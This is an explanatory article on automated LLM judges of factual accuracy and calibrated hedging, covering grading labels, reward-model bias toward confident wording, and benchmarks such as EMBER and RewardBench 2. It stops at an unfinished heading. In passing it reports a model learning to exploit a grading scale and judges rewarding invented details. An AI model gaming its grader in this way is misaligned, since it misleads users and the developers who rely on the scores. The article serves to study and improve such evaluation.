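# Automated judges of factual accuracy and calibrated uncertainty in language model answers

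## What an automated judge does, and one question with eight answers

An automated judge is a language model that grades or ranks the answers of other language models. Research papers also call it an autorater, a grader or an LLM (large language model) judge. Developers use one where simpler checks fail. A program that compares strings of characters can mark a multiple-choice test, but it will treat "1948", "in 1948" and "nineteen forty-eight" as three different answers, and it can't grade a paragraph. People can read paragraphs, but not as fast as models write them. The judge is usually a general-purpose model given a prompt, which is a written instruction that explains how to grade. Some developers train a model specially for the job.

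A judge of factual reliability has to score whether the claims in an answer are true and whether the answer expresses only as much certainty as the model has grounds for. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself. A judge of helpfulness instead estimates which answer a user would prefer overall.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge always receives a question and an answer. In reference-based judging, it also receives a reference answer that the developers know or believe to be correct (called a "gold answer" or "gold target" in many papers), so it only has to compare the two answers. In reference-free judging, it has no reference answer and relies on what it learned in training or on other material, such as search results or a document that the answer must follow.

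*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, uses several of these arrangements. For short factual questions, the judge compares the answer with a reference answer. For long answers about a document, it checks the answer against the document. For questions about pictures, it uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In one of these questions, the model must identify a Mexican locomotive from a picture and give the year it was introduced. Human annotators wrote the rubric, which lists two essential facts (the engine's name and the year 1949) and a few optional ones. The judge gives separate verdicts on whether the answer covers the essential facts and whether anything in it contradicts the rubric, the picture or common knowledge, and the answer must pass both.

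Verdicts also differ in form. A pointwise judge grades a single answer with a label or a number, while a pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question and returns a preference. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training the company's language model Beam, describes a judge of each type. For short factual questions, a pointwise judge compares Beam's answer with a reference answer. For open-ended conversation, a pairwise judge compares Beam's answer with an "anchor", a fixed answer from another model, and rates Beam's answer on a five-level scale from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. Unlike a reference answer, the anchor is an answer for Beam to beat.

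Judges have two main uses, grading benchmarks and training models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which developers compare models. The judge's verdicts add up to a score for each model, and the model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. A reward model is a model that developers fit to human judgements so that its output can serve as this reward. When it is a language model that writes out its verdict, Reflection and others call it a generative reward model. A judge's mistakes do more harm in training, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards, whereas a mistake on a benchmark only shifts a model's score.

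### Three labels

Much of the grading of short factual answers is based on a scheme from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. The paper addresses hallucination, which it defines as false output or answers that no evidence supports. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns one letter that stands for one of three labels.

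An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, which is wording such as "I think" or "probably" that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. The third label, not attempted, covers answers that neither give the reference answer in full nor contradict it, such as "I don't know" or a suggestion that the user search the internet.

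The third label distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary test, in which a blank and a mistake both earn nothing. It lets a judge record that a model held back, but it also has to cover all the other kinds of answers that are neither right nor wrong.

### One question, eight answers

Reflection's report includes this sample question: "In what year did photographer Herman Leonard open his own studio in Greenwich Village?" The reference answer is 1948. The question is closed-book, meaning the model must answer from memory, without a search tool. The eight answers in the table are illustrations, not model outputs.

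| | Answer | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | "1948." | Plain and correct |
| B | "He opened it in 1953, at 41 Perry Street." | Confident and wrong, with an invented street address |
| C | "I think it was 1948, but I'm not certain." | Hedged and correct |
| D | "I think it was 1953, but I'm not certain." | Hedged and wrong |
| E | "In the late 1940s." | True but less exact than the question asks |
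| F | "I don't know." | Abstention |
| G | "Accounts of his early career differ, and dates from that period need care." | Evasive answer |
| H | "It was 1947, 1948 or 1949." | Three years offered at once |

The three labels are enough to grade A, B and F. A is correct, B is incorrect because 1953 contradicts 1948, and F is not attempted. F is an abstention, a clear statement that the model does not know or will not guess. How many points an abstention should get relative to a wrong answer is a separate scoring decision.

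Even in B, the label misses a fabricated specific (an invented name, date, number, quotation or citation presented as fact). B would be just as incorrect without the invented address. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version of the benchmark, instructs the judge to look only at the part that answers the question and to disregard anything extra that does not contradict the reference answer. Under that rule, "1948, at 41 Perry Street" would count as correct despite the invented address.

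For the other five answers, the label depends on who wrote the judge's instructions.

C and D each name one year but express doubt about it. Wei and colleagues grade only the year, so C is correct and D is incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) goes further and instructs the judge to ignore linguistic cues altogether and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. Reflection's judge, by contrast, treats a hedged commitment as an abstention, which puts C, D and F in one class. The company reasons that other tasks call for tentative answers, and a model that learned to replace every tentative answer with a clean refusal might do the same there. Reflection had earlier used a five-step scale that ranked a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, an abstention, a hedged wrong one and a confident wrong one (A, C, F, D, B in the table). It dropped the scale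 after the model learned to exploit it.

E is true, since 1948 lies in the late 1940s, but it doesn't give a year, and it could earn any of three labels depending on the grading rules. The closest rule in SimpleQA concerns numbers. If the reference answer is 120k, "more than 50k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. By analogy, E is not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth label, partially correct, for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. It is debatable whether "the late 1940s" is nearly complete. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing context in a model's parameters, uses a shorter prompt that counts incomplete answers as incorrect and reserves not attempted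 for abstentions and answers "too vague to make a factual claim". E does make a factual claim, so incorrect seems the better label there.

G is evasive because it neither commits to a claim about the year nor plainly states that the model does not know. It is also true. The Lucie Awards, a photography prize, date the studio to 1949 in their profile of Leonard, while Leonard himself gave 1948 in an interview with All About Jazz. A judge that only looked for false claims would therefore find nothing wrong with G, though a reader who wanted the year would still not have it. F is more useful in one respect, because after reading it the user knows to look elsewhere.

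The definition of Wei and colleagues gives G and F the same label, since neither answer contradicts 1948, and the wording in *Cortex* suggests the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* reserves the label not attempted for empty answers and abstentions. Read literally, that makes G incorrect, because G neither matches the reference answer nor abstains. The revised prompt in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark of the same design, also narrows that label to cases in which the model recognises its own lack of knowledge, and counts false refusals and irrelevant answers as incorrect. G's label would then depend on whether the judge considers a remark about differing accounts irrelevant to a question about a year.

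H contains the right year along with two others. Wei and colleagues show the judge a similar case, an answer that gives three different pairs of names for Barack Obama's two daughters, and mark it incorrect. Haas and colleagues instead grade this kind of answer as not attempted unless it finally settles on one candidate, so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses. Their rule is easier to defend logically, since "1947, 1948 or 1949" is a true statement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* counts an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference answer, and a list that includes 1948 arguably covers it. Jackson and colleagues label an answer not attempted when it first admits ignorance and then mentions two people who might be right. H doesn't fit that pattern, but it would if it began with "I don't know, but".

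Cheng and colleagues add one more label, unknown, for cases where the judge is unsure whether the answer agrees with the reference answer. The label therefore records the judge's doubt and doesn't measure doubt in the answer.

### Being right and having grounds to be sure

Answers A and C give the right year, and B and D give a wrong one. A and B state the year flatly, while C and D hedge. Whether an answer's tone was justified depends on what information the model had, so it can't be judged from the year alone.

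Suppose a model has retained nothing about Leonard and answers "1948" because many American photographers went into business after the war. Its answer is accurate, but its certainty has no basis. A second model has learned the Lucie Awards profile and answers "1949." That is wrong according to the reference answer, but the model had a respectable source and some reason to sound sure. A third model was trained on dozens of documents that agree on 1948, yet it answers with C. That answer is correct but expresses more doubt than the model has reason to.

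Reflection's report draws a related distinction between accuracy, which is whether the answer is correct, and calibration, which also covers whether the model should have answered at all. A judge needs more than a reference answer to assess calibration. The lucky guess, "1948.", has the same text as an answer from solid knowledge, so any judge that receives only the question, the answer and the key will give both the same label. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at many answers from the same model and compare how sure it sounds with how often it is right.

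## How judges of factual reliability differ from judges of helpfulness

Users generally want true answers, so a helpfulness judge and a factual-reliability judge will often agree. They disagree about well-written answers that are wrong and badly written ones that are right. During training, a helpfulness judge can therefore reward a model just for sounding better.

### A helpfulness rubric with nine attributes

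Reflection makes Beam more helpful in conversation by using a pairwise judge that compares its answers with an anchor. The judge's rubric lists nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Coverage means addressing every relevant part of the request in enough depth, and focus means avoiding tangents, filler and repetition. Correctness includes both parts of factual reliability, accurate information and an appropriate expression of confidence or doubt. But the judge returns a single overall preference, so an answer with a wrong date can still be preferred if it does better on the other eight attributes.

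Reflection tuned the rubric on a companion judge that ranks finished models against each other. Every two weeks, annotators rated fresh answers to 200–300 prompts on each attribute and gave an overall preference. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection took the mean of the three who agreed most. It then tried variants of the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with these labels more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. The resulting judge predicts human preference very well. It predicted that Beam would beat the rival model GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

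Reflection also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many ratings. It found one dominant "quality" factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, so this factor accounts for roughly 90% (0.95 squared) of the variation in what people preferred. The separate ratings mostly rose and fell together. Perhaps good models tend to give answers that are accurate, clear and complete. Or annotators may form a general impression of an answer that influences each rating, including the one for correctness.

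*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found signs of such a general impression among crowdworkers. Annotators saw some answers that belonged to a different question. Pairing an answer with the wrong question makes it irrelevant but adds no false statements, and the instructions asked annotators to judge factual errors in absolute terms. The annotators still marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers. If Reflection's annotators behave similarly, their correctness ratings partly measure how much they liked the answer.

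The weights in the rubric also change. Coverage had the largest influence on preference when Beam was weak, but as Beam improved, focus gained influence and coverage lost it. Reflection recalibrates its judges for this reason. It also subtracts a penalty for length, because the judge used in training favoured longer answers.

Reflection checks facts separately from this judge. Before using an answer as an anchor, it checked that the answer's claims were correct and up to date, and it dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. Factual questions such as the one about Leonard's studio go to the pointwise judge instead and make up only about 3% of Beam's reinforcement learning tasks.

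### What each judge looks at and what it penalises

A helpfulness judge gives one verdict on the whole answer. A factual-reliability judge can do the same for a one-line answer, but it has to check each claim in a longer text. For example, a biography of Leonard might make thirty claims, two of them false. A reader who doesn't check them may find it excellent, and a helpfulness judge may well prefer it to a shorter biography with no errors. A judge that checks each claim reports the two false ones however good the prose is. For long answers about documents, Reflection uses both approaches, with one judge checking that the response addresses every part of the request and another checking that the documents support each claim.

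The two judges also need different evidence. A judge can assess tone, clarity and coverage from the text alone, but usually needs outside knowledge or a search to tell whether a claim is true. The annotators in the study by Hosking and colleagues agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal, which is easy to see from the text (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and less closely on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

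Developers can go further and hide the answer's wording from the judge. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses one prompt to extract the model's final answer and its stated confidence as separate fields, with "ABSTAIN" in place of the answer if the model declined. A grader then compares only the extracted answer with the reference answer. If the model wrote "I think it was 1948, but I'm not certain", the grader would see only "1948" from that response, so the hedge couldn't affect the grade.

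A judge that checks facts can still be swayed by impressions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that used tools to inspect the same database migration. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from a supposed expert. It deferred to the note and failed the run, scoring it 0.70, while the other judge scored it 0.99.

Judges of factual reliability and judges of helpfulness weigh errors and omissions differently. Hosking and colleagues had one group of people mark ten types of error in 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) and another group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Reflection's helpfulness training has a similar slant by design, because its grader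 penalises withheld content, such as an unwarranted refusal or a clarifying question in place of an answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. A factual-reliability judge penalises a false answer more than an abstention, because a false date leaves the user worse off than hearing "I don't know".

A helpfulness judge that values coverage will also tend to reward an extra address or date. A factual-reliability judge should give each extra detail no credit until the detail is confirmed, because it is another claim that could be false.

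The table ranks the eight answers about Leonard's studio under each approach. The ranks follow from the reasoning above and no judge produced them. The helpfulness judge has no reference answer and is assumed not to know the year.

| Rank | Helpfulness judge, no reference answer | Factual-reliability judge, reference answer 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B: 1953, with an invented address | A: 1948 |
| 2 | A: 1948 | C: "I think it was 1948" |
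| 3 | C: "I think it was 1948" (level with D) | E: "In the late 1940s" |
| 4 | D: "I think it was 1953" (level with C) | H: "1947, 1948 or 1949" |
| 5 | H: "1947, 1948 or 1949" | F: "I don't know" |
| 6 | E: "In the late 1940s" | G: "Accounts … differ" |
| 7 | G: "Accounts … differ" | D: "I think it was 1953" |
| 8 | F: "I don't know" | B: 1953, with an invented address |

B ranks first for helpfulness but last for factual reliability. It gives a year, sounds sure and adds an address, and a helpfulness judge that can't check the facts has no reason to mark it down. A might rank above B if that judge gives more weight to focus than to coverage. The helpfulness judge rates C and D equally because they differ only in the year. It ranks F last because F openly refuses to answer, while G at least discusses the topic.

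Some rankings in the right-hand column are debatable. A ranks above C on the assumption that the model had good grounds for answering 1948. If it was guessing, C is more honest and should rank first. H names a narrower range than E, and ranks below it only because a judge that rewards lists of candidates encourages models to produce more of them.

### People and reward models favour confident wording

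Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to notice. They told models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the annotators. The study covered 1,500 texts. Because the instructions might change the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

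The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the authors did, and they missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more errors in cautious text than in text written without an instruction on tone, while the authors found fewer. The authors think they found fewer because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

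Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison of error counts, because a model may have more to be assertive about when its answers are better. The study also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The paper describes this result as preliminary because the two models differ in other ways.

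Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from an existing benchmark, which labels the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". To each answer they added a line with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In one condition, they compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. The models also picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without the scores when it had a high score and the chosen answer had a low one.

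Most reward models learn from pairs like these. The model gives each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers determines how likely people are to prefer one answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Ordinary preference data rarely include stated confidence, so nothing in training tells the model that a high score on a bad answer is a fault. Leng and colleagues therefore made four versions of each pair, with high and low confidence on both answers, and trained the reward model further to minimise

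−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they come with high confidence, and the second trains it to score rejected answers higher when they come with low confidence. After training, the reward model scored the less confident copy of a rejected answer higher, and it distinguished chosen from rejected answers about as well as before.

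Their other method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r for the rest, and then adds 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5) to r, where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1 and the average is a running one over earlier rewards. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below it loses 0.8.

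Both methods reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in the two models they trained, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the retrained reward model cut this gap by 6.44 percentage points for Llama3-8B, while accuracy rose by 2.73 points. However, neither method uses a reference answer during training. A "chosen" answer is one that someone preferred, and an above-average reward is a reward model's estimate that people would prefer the answer. Both methods therefore tie confidence to preference, which is useful for factual reliability only to the extent that people prefer true answers.

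*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether reward models can recognise true answers. Of its 1,865 prompts, 475 are factual. Each of these comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model has to give the accurate one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some of the inaccurate answers are ordinary mistakes, and others come from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models labelled every answer independently, and the authors kept an answer only if both agreed on its accuracy.

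LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b had the best factuality score among the models at the top of the overall ranking, at 87.2%. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.6% on factuality but 98.4% on the focus prompts, which test whether a judge can tell an on-topic answer from off-topic ones. Some general-purpose models used as judges scored lower on factuality, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 67.4%. Even the best score means picking an inaccurate answer about one time in eight. These scores may also overstate the judges' accuracy, since any error subtle enough that the two labelling models disagreed about it or both overlooked it is either missing from the test or mislabelled.

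Malik and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of preference data. One set helped most with focus and safety, another helped most with factuality, and mixing the two gave the best average score. This suggests that recognising a good answer and recognising a true one are partly separate skills, and that more data for one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

### EMBER and the penalty for hedging

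Leng and colleagues tested reward models on confidence stated as a number. Language models more often express doubt in words, and *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) examines how judges respond to such wording. It introduces EMBER, a two-part benchmark for judges.

The first part has 2,000 question-answering items. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The answers come from GPT-4 and Microsoft's "new Bing", and humans had already marked each one right or wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer twice, once with a phrase that adds certainty ("I am confident that") and once with a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"). The researchers drew these phrases from the twenty most common of each kind in real model output, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. The facts in the answer stay the same,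 so a judge of correctness should give all three versions the same verdict.

The second part has 823 pairwise items, each with an instruction, a correct output and an incorrect one. Each output can be plain, hedged or emphatic, which gives nine combinations. The judge has no reference answer here, and it evaluates each pair in both orders to average out any preference for the first or second position.

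The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the five judges tested. The single-answer columns cover the 844 correct answers from GPT-4, and the pair columns show how often the judge picked the correct output when the incorrect one was plain.

| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, hedged | Pair, correct output plain | Pair, correct output hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
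| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. When it judged answers in pairs, it did worse than chance. It correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged, but this was because it rejected hedged answers in general, not because it had become better at finding errors.

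The paper concludes that larger, more capable judges are less affected. The two Llama models support this, since on single answers the small one dropped 47.2 points and the large one 3.0. When judging pairs, the two strongest OpenAI models also had the smallest drops. GPT-4o is an exception on single answers, where it dropped 19.0 points, more than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4-turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more correct answers when they were hedged. On answers from new Bing, GPT-4o dropped only 6.6 points, so the size of the effect depends on the answers as well as the judge.

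Phrases of certainty hurt answers less than hedges did, but they didn't help. Llama-3-8B accepted 90.1% of the correct GPT-4 answers that began with something like "I am confident that", compared with 95.0% of the plain ones. In EMBER, most judges favored plain statements over emphatic ones, and emphatic ones over hedged ones. This is compatible with Leng and colleagues' result, which was a preference for high confidence scores over low ones.

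People did not show this bias in EMBER's comparison. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 question-answering items. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Hosking and colleagues' annotators did trust assertive text too much, but they had to find errors on their own, while EMBER's had a reference answer and only needed to compare two short texts. A reference answer seems to protect people from the influence of tone, but it did not protect Llama-3-8B or GPT-4o to the same degree.

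EMBER also tested how hedging affects comparisons between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge and no hedges, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's outputs only reduced its share to 22.8%, so a ranking based on this judge would have put the weaker model well ahead. Several changes to the judges' prompts reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Part of what EMBER counts as bias could be a disagreement about how to grade hedged answers. Some of its hedges are strong, and one item begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". A judge limited to the labels correct and incorrect might reasonably read that as a refusal to answer. Reflection's strict judge would call it an abstention, as it does with every hedged commitment. This explanation is weaker for pairwise comparisons, where the judge only has to pick the correct output and the alternative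 is false.

### A retest in four languages

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) set out to extend EMBER's finding beyond English but found something different. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 5,120 items built from 320 short factual questions. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer is written in both an assertive and a hedged style in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always has the reference answer.

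A pilot with 80 items seemed to confirm the penalty. The judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers and only 60% of correct hedged ones. A review of the errors showed that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could plausibly have misread them. The pilot was also small, with five questions and 20 correct answers in each style, so the gap between 95% and 60% is a difference of seven answers.

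After the templates were rewritten and quality checks were added, the judge reached 99.8% pointwise accuracy on the full benchmark for both assertive and hedged answers. It accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones. None of its ten errors had to do with hedging, and seven came from a question where the benchmark wrongly counted "Luna" as an incorrect name for the Moon.

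Then they asked the same judge to compare two answers, choosing the more correct one or declaring a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When the judge had a reference answer, it almost never preferred a confident wrong answer to a correct one (bottom row). It did worse in the top row, where a tie was available and was the right verdict in all 1,280 cases. GPT-4o-mini could declare ties, since it did so for most of the pairs in which both answers were wrong, but when both were right, it treated the assertive wording as more correct.

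These findings don't necessarily overturn EMBER's. The repaired templates explain why the pilot went wrong, but they can't explain EMBER's results, which come from human-edited English text. The hedges also differ. PolyJudge-Uncertain uses mild ones like "I think" and "probably", which a judge may accept while rejecting "I'm not sure, but". Datta and Baitalik tested a single judge on one-sentence answers, and they describe the pairwise result as specific to this kind of task. The short assertive answer may win partly because it resembles the short reference answer. The study does establish that a judge can pass a pointwise test for hedging bias almost perfectly and still have an extreme preference in pairs, so anyone who wants to use a judge for comparisons has to test it on them.

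### Judges of 2026

The judges in these two studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent tests of newer judges mostly cover other biases. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their tests include fake citations, padding, emotional tone and claims that most people prefer one of the answers. The 2026 models hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. None of the tests adds or removes a hedge, so they don't show how these models would treat "I think it was 1948".

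The same study covers eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. They are much cheaper than ordinary judges but more easily swayed. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in this test reach the correct result and the better one is just clearer and more coherent, so the tone decided between two correct answers, much as assertiveness did in PolyJudge-Uncertain. Judging by the probabilities, most of the cues mainly flipped verdicts the model was already unsure about. Well-calibrated probabilities didn't protect a model from bias.

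Other tests from 2026 also suggest that better judges are less biased, but still biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the answers swapped places, and MiniMax's models did so in 12% to 15%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve kinds of bias and reports that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of them. One of its examples is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader in the ranking by Malik and colleagues. Hedging probably still affects verdicts too, but a current judge might well penalize it much less than Llama-3-8B did.

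### When the direct answer is better

If two answers are both right, the direct one is shorter and easier to use, so a judge may have reason to prefer it. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level gains nothing from "I think it's probably 100 °C", and the hedge might lead them to check a fact that needs no checking. A helpfulness judge is right to prefer a plain "100 °C" here, and a factual-reliability judge should agree, because the hedge expresses unwarranted doubt.

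The Leonard question is different if the model barely knows the answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions of this kind and gets 60 right. If it states every date plainly, the user receives 40 false dates with no warning. If it hedges, a user who is about to print a date in an exhibition catalogue knows to look it up first. Hedging wastes some of the user's time on the 60 correct answers, but it can prevent a mistake on each of the other 40. A judge that compares only correct answers with each other accounts for the wasted time but not for the prevented mistakes.

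The judge has the reference answer, so it can tell that "1948" and "I think it was 1948" are both right. The user doesn't have it and must decide how far to rely on the answer given. The argument for treating the two answers alike because both are right is therefore weaker than it looks.

In Datta and Baitalik's results, hedging did not help wrong answers either. When both answers in a pair were wrong, a judge that valued honest doubt would favour the hedged one. GPT-4o-mini called 89% of these pairs a tie, and in the rest it chose the assertive answer almost four times as often as the hedged one. A model competing for this judge's approval would therefore do better without hedges, however often it was right.

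Hedges can also be useless when the model is unsure. If it puts "I think" in front of all 100 answers, the user learns that the model is unreliable in general but not which dates to check. Removing the hedges then loses little information, at least for a user who already knows the model's record. Stating a best guess plainly is fine in a pub quiz, but a wrong drug dose stated plainly could hurt someone. So the preference for directness is justified when the model is nearly always right on questions of that kind, and it can be harmless when a mistake would have minor consequences. A pairwise judge that sees one question and two answers usually has no information about the model's record.

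One way to limit a judge's preference for direct answers is to compare its size with the judge's preference for true ones. *RewardBench 2* makes this kind of comparison for equally correct answers in Ties, a set of 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The correct answers differ in content ("red" or "green") and not in tone, but the same measure would work for "1948" and "I think it was 1948", with "1953" as the wrong answer. A judge could then favour "1948" slightly, as long as it scored both correct versions well above "1953".

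## How a judge decides whether a claim is true

A judge can compare a claim with a reference answer, search for evidence about it, or rely on what it learned in training. The choice depends mostly on whether the developers have reference answers. A long answer contains dozens of claims that nobody has checked in advance, so a judge of long answers usually has to search. Relying on training takes the least work but is the least accurate method.

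### Comparing the answer with a reference

The SimpleQA grader is a ChatGPT model with a long prompt that gives examples of the three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted) and adds some rules. Most of the rules cover how closely an answer has to match the reference answer. A number must match to the reference answer's last significant figure, so if the reference is 120k, 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect. The answer only has to include what the question asked for, and a misspelt name is fine if it clearly means the same person. A single word can change the label, since "100k" is incorrect but "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

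When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with the grader on two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of them were right. If the 944 answers it accepted were all right, the grader rejected about 1.6% of the right answers. Another 28 were marked incorrect because of faults in the benchmark, such as reputable sources that disagree on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. On a faulty question, a grader that follows its instructions perfectly can mark a right answer wrong. Haas and colleagues also found incorrect reference answers in the benchmark, and their cleaned-up version keeps only 1,000 questions.

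The grader can also do worse on a different model's answers. *KoSimpleQA* reports that on answers from the model HCX SEED 14B Think, the grader with its original prompt agreed with human experts on only 75.27% of the choices between "incorrect" and "not attempted". It too often labeled wrong answers "not attempted". Agreement rose to 97.58% after the researchers added three kinds of counterexample to the prompt.

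Cheng and colleagues adapted the SimpleQA grader for FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's leaderboard that tests what a model can recall without tools. This part has 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They added the label "unknown" so that the judge isn't forced to guess, and the paper reports that this makes the grades more accurate.

Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every answer three times, and the score is the average. If two of the three grades are "correct", the answer earns two thirds of a point. Averaging reduces random variation between the judge's verdicts on the same input, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also ranked on the leaderboard and drafted the initial reference answers, which people then verified, so it might favour its own answers. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel made up of Gemini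 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This is reassuring, although Gemini supplied a third of the panel's grades.

The leaderboard reports accuracy over all questions and "attempted accuracy", which excludes the questions a model declined. The two measures can rank models differently. OpenAI's o3 has higher overall accuracy than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 has higher attempted accuracy (64.3% against 58.2%).

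In other recent checks, judges with reference answers agreed closely with people on short factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge matched a human annotator on 98.0% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. Agreement was lower in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests questions about statutes, with the judge and people agreeing on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge was stricter than people in nearly all the disagreements. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted 3% of the answers that people rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were true but less specific than the reference answer, like "in the late 1940s" for the year of Leonard's studio.

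A reference answer can also be incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), it can omit correct but less specific answers, or list only some of the answers to a question that has many. A judge that sees only the reference gives the omitted answers low scores, and averaging over several judges doesn't help because they all use the same incomplete reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one that follows the reference it receives, even if the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. The verdict is then only as accurate as the reference. This makes errors easier to trace, because a developer can correct a bad reference answer but can't easily correct what the judge learned.

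### Checking a long answer claim by claim

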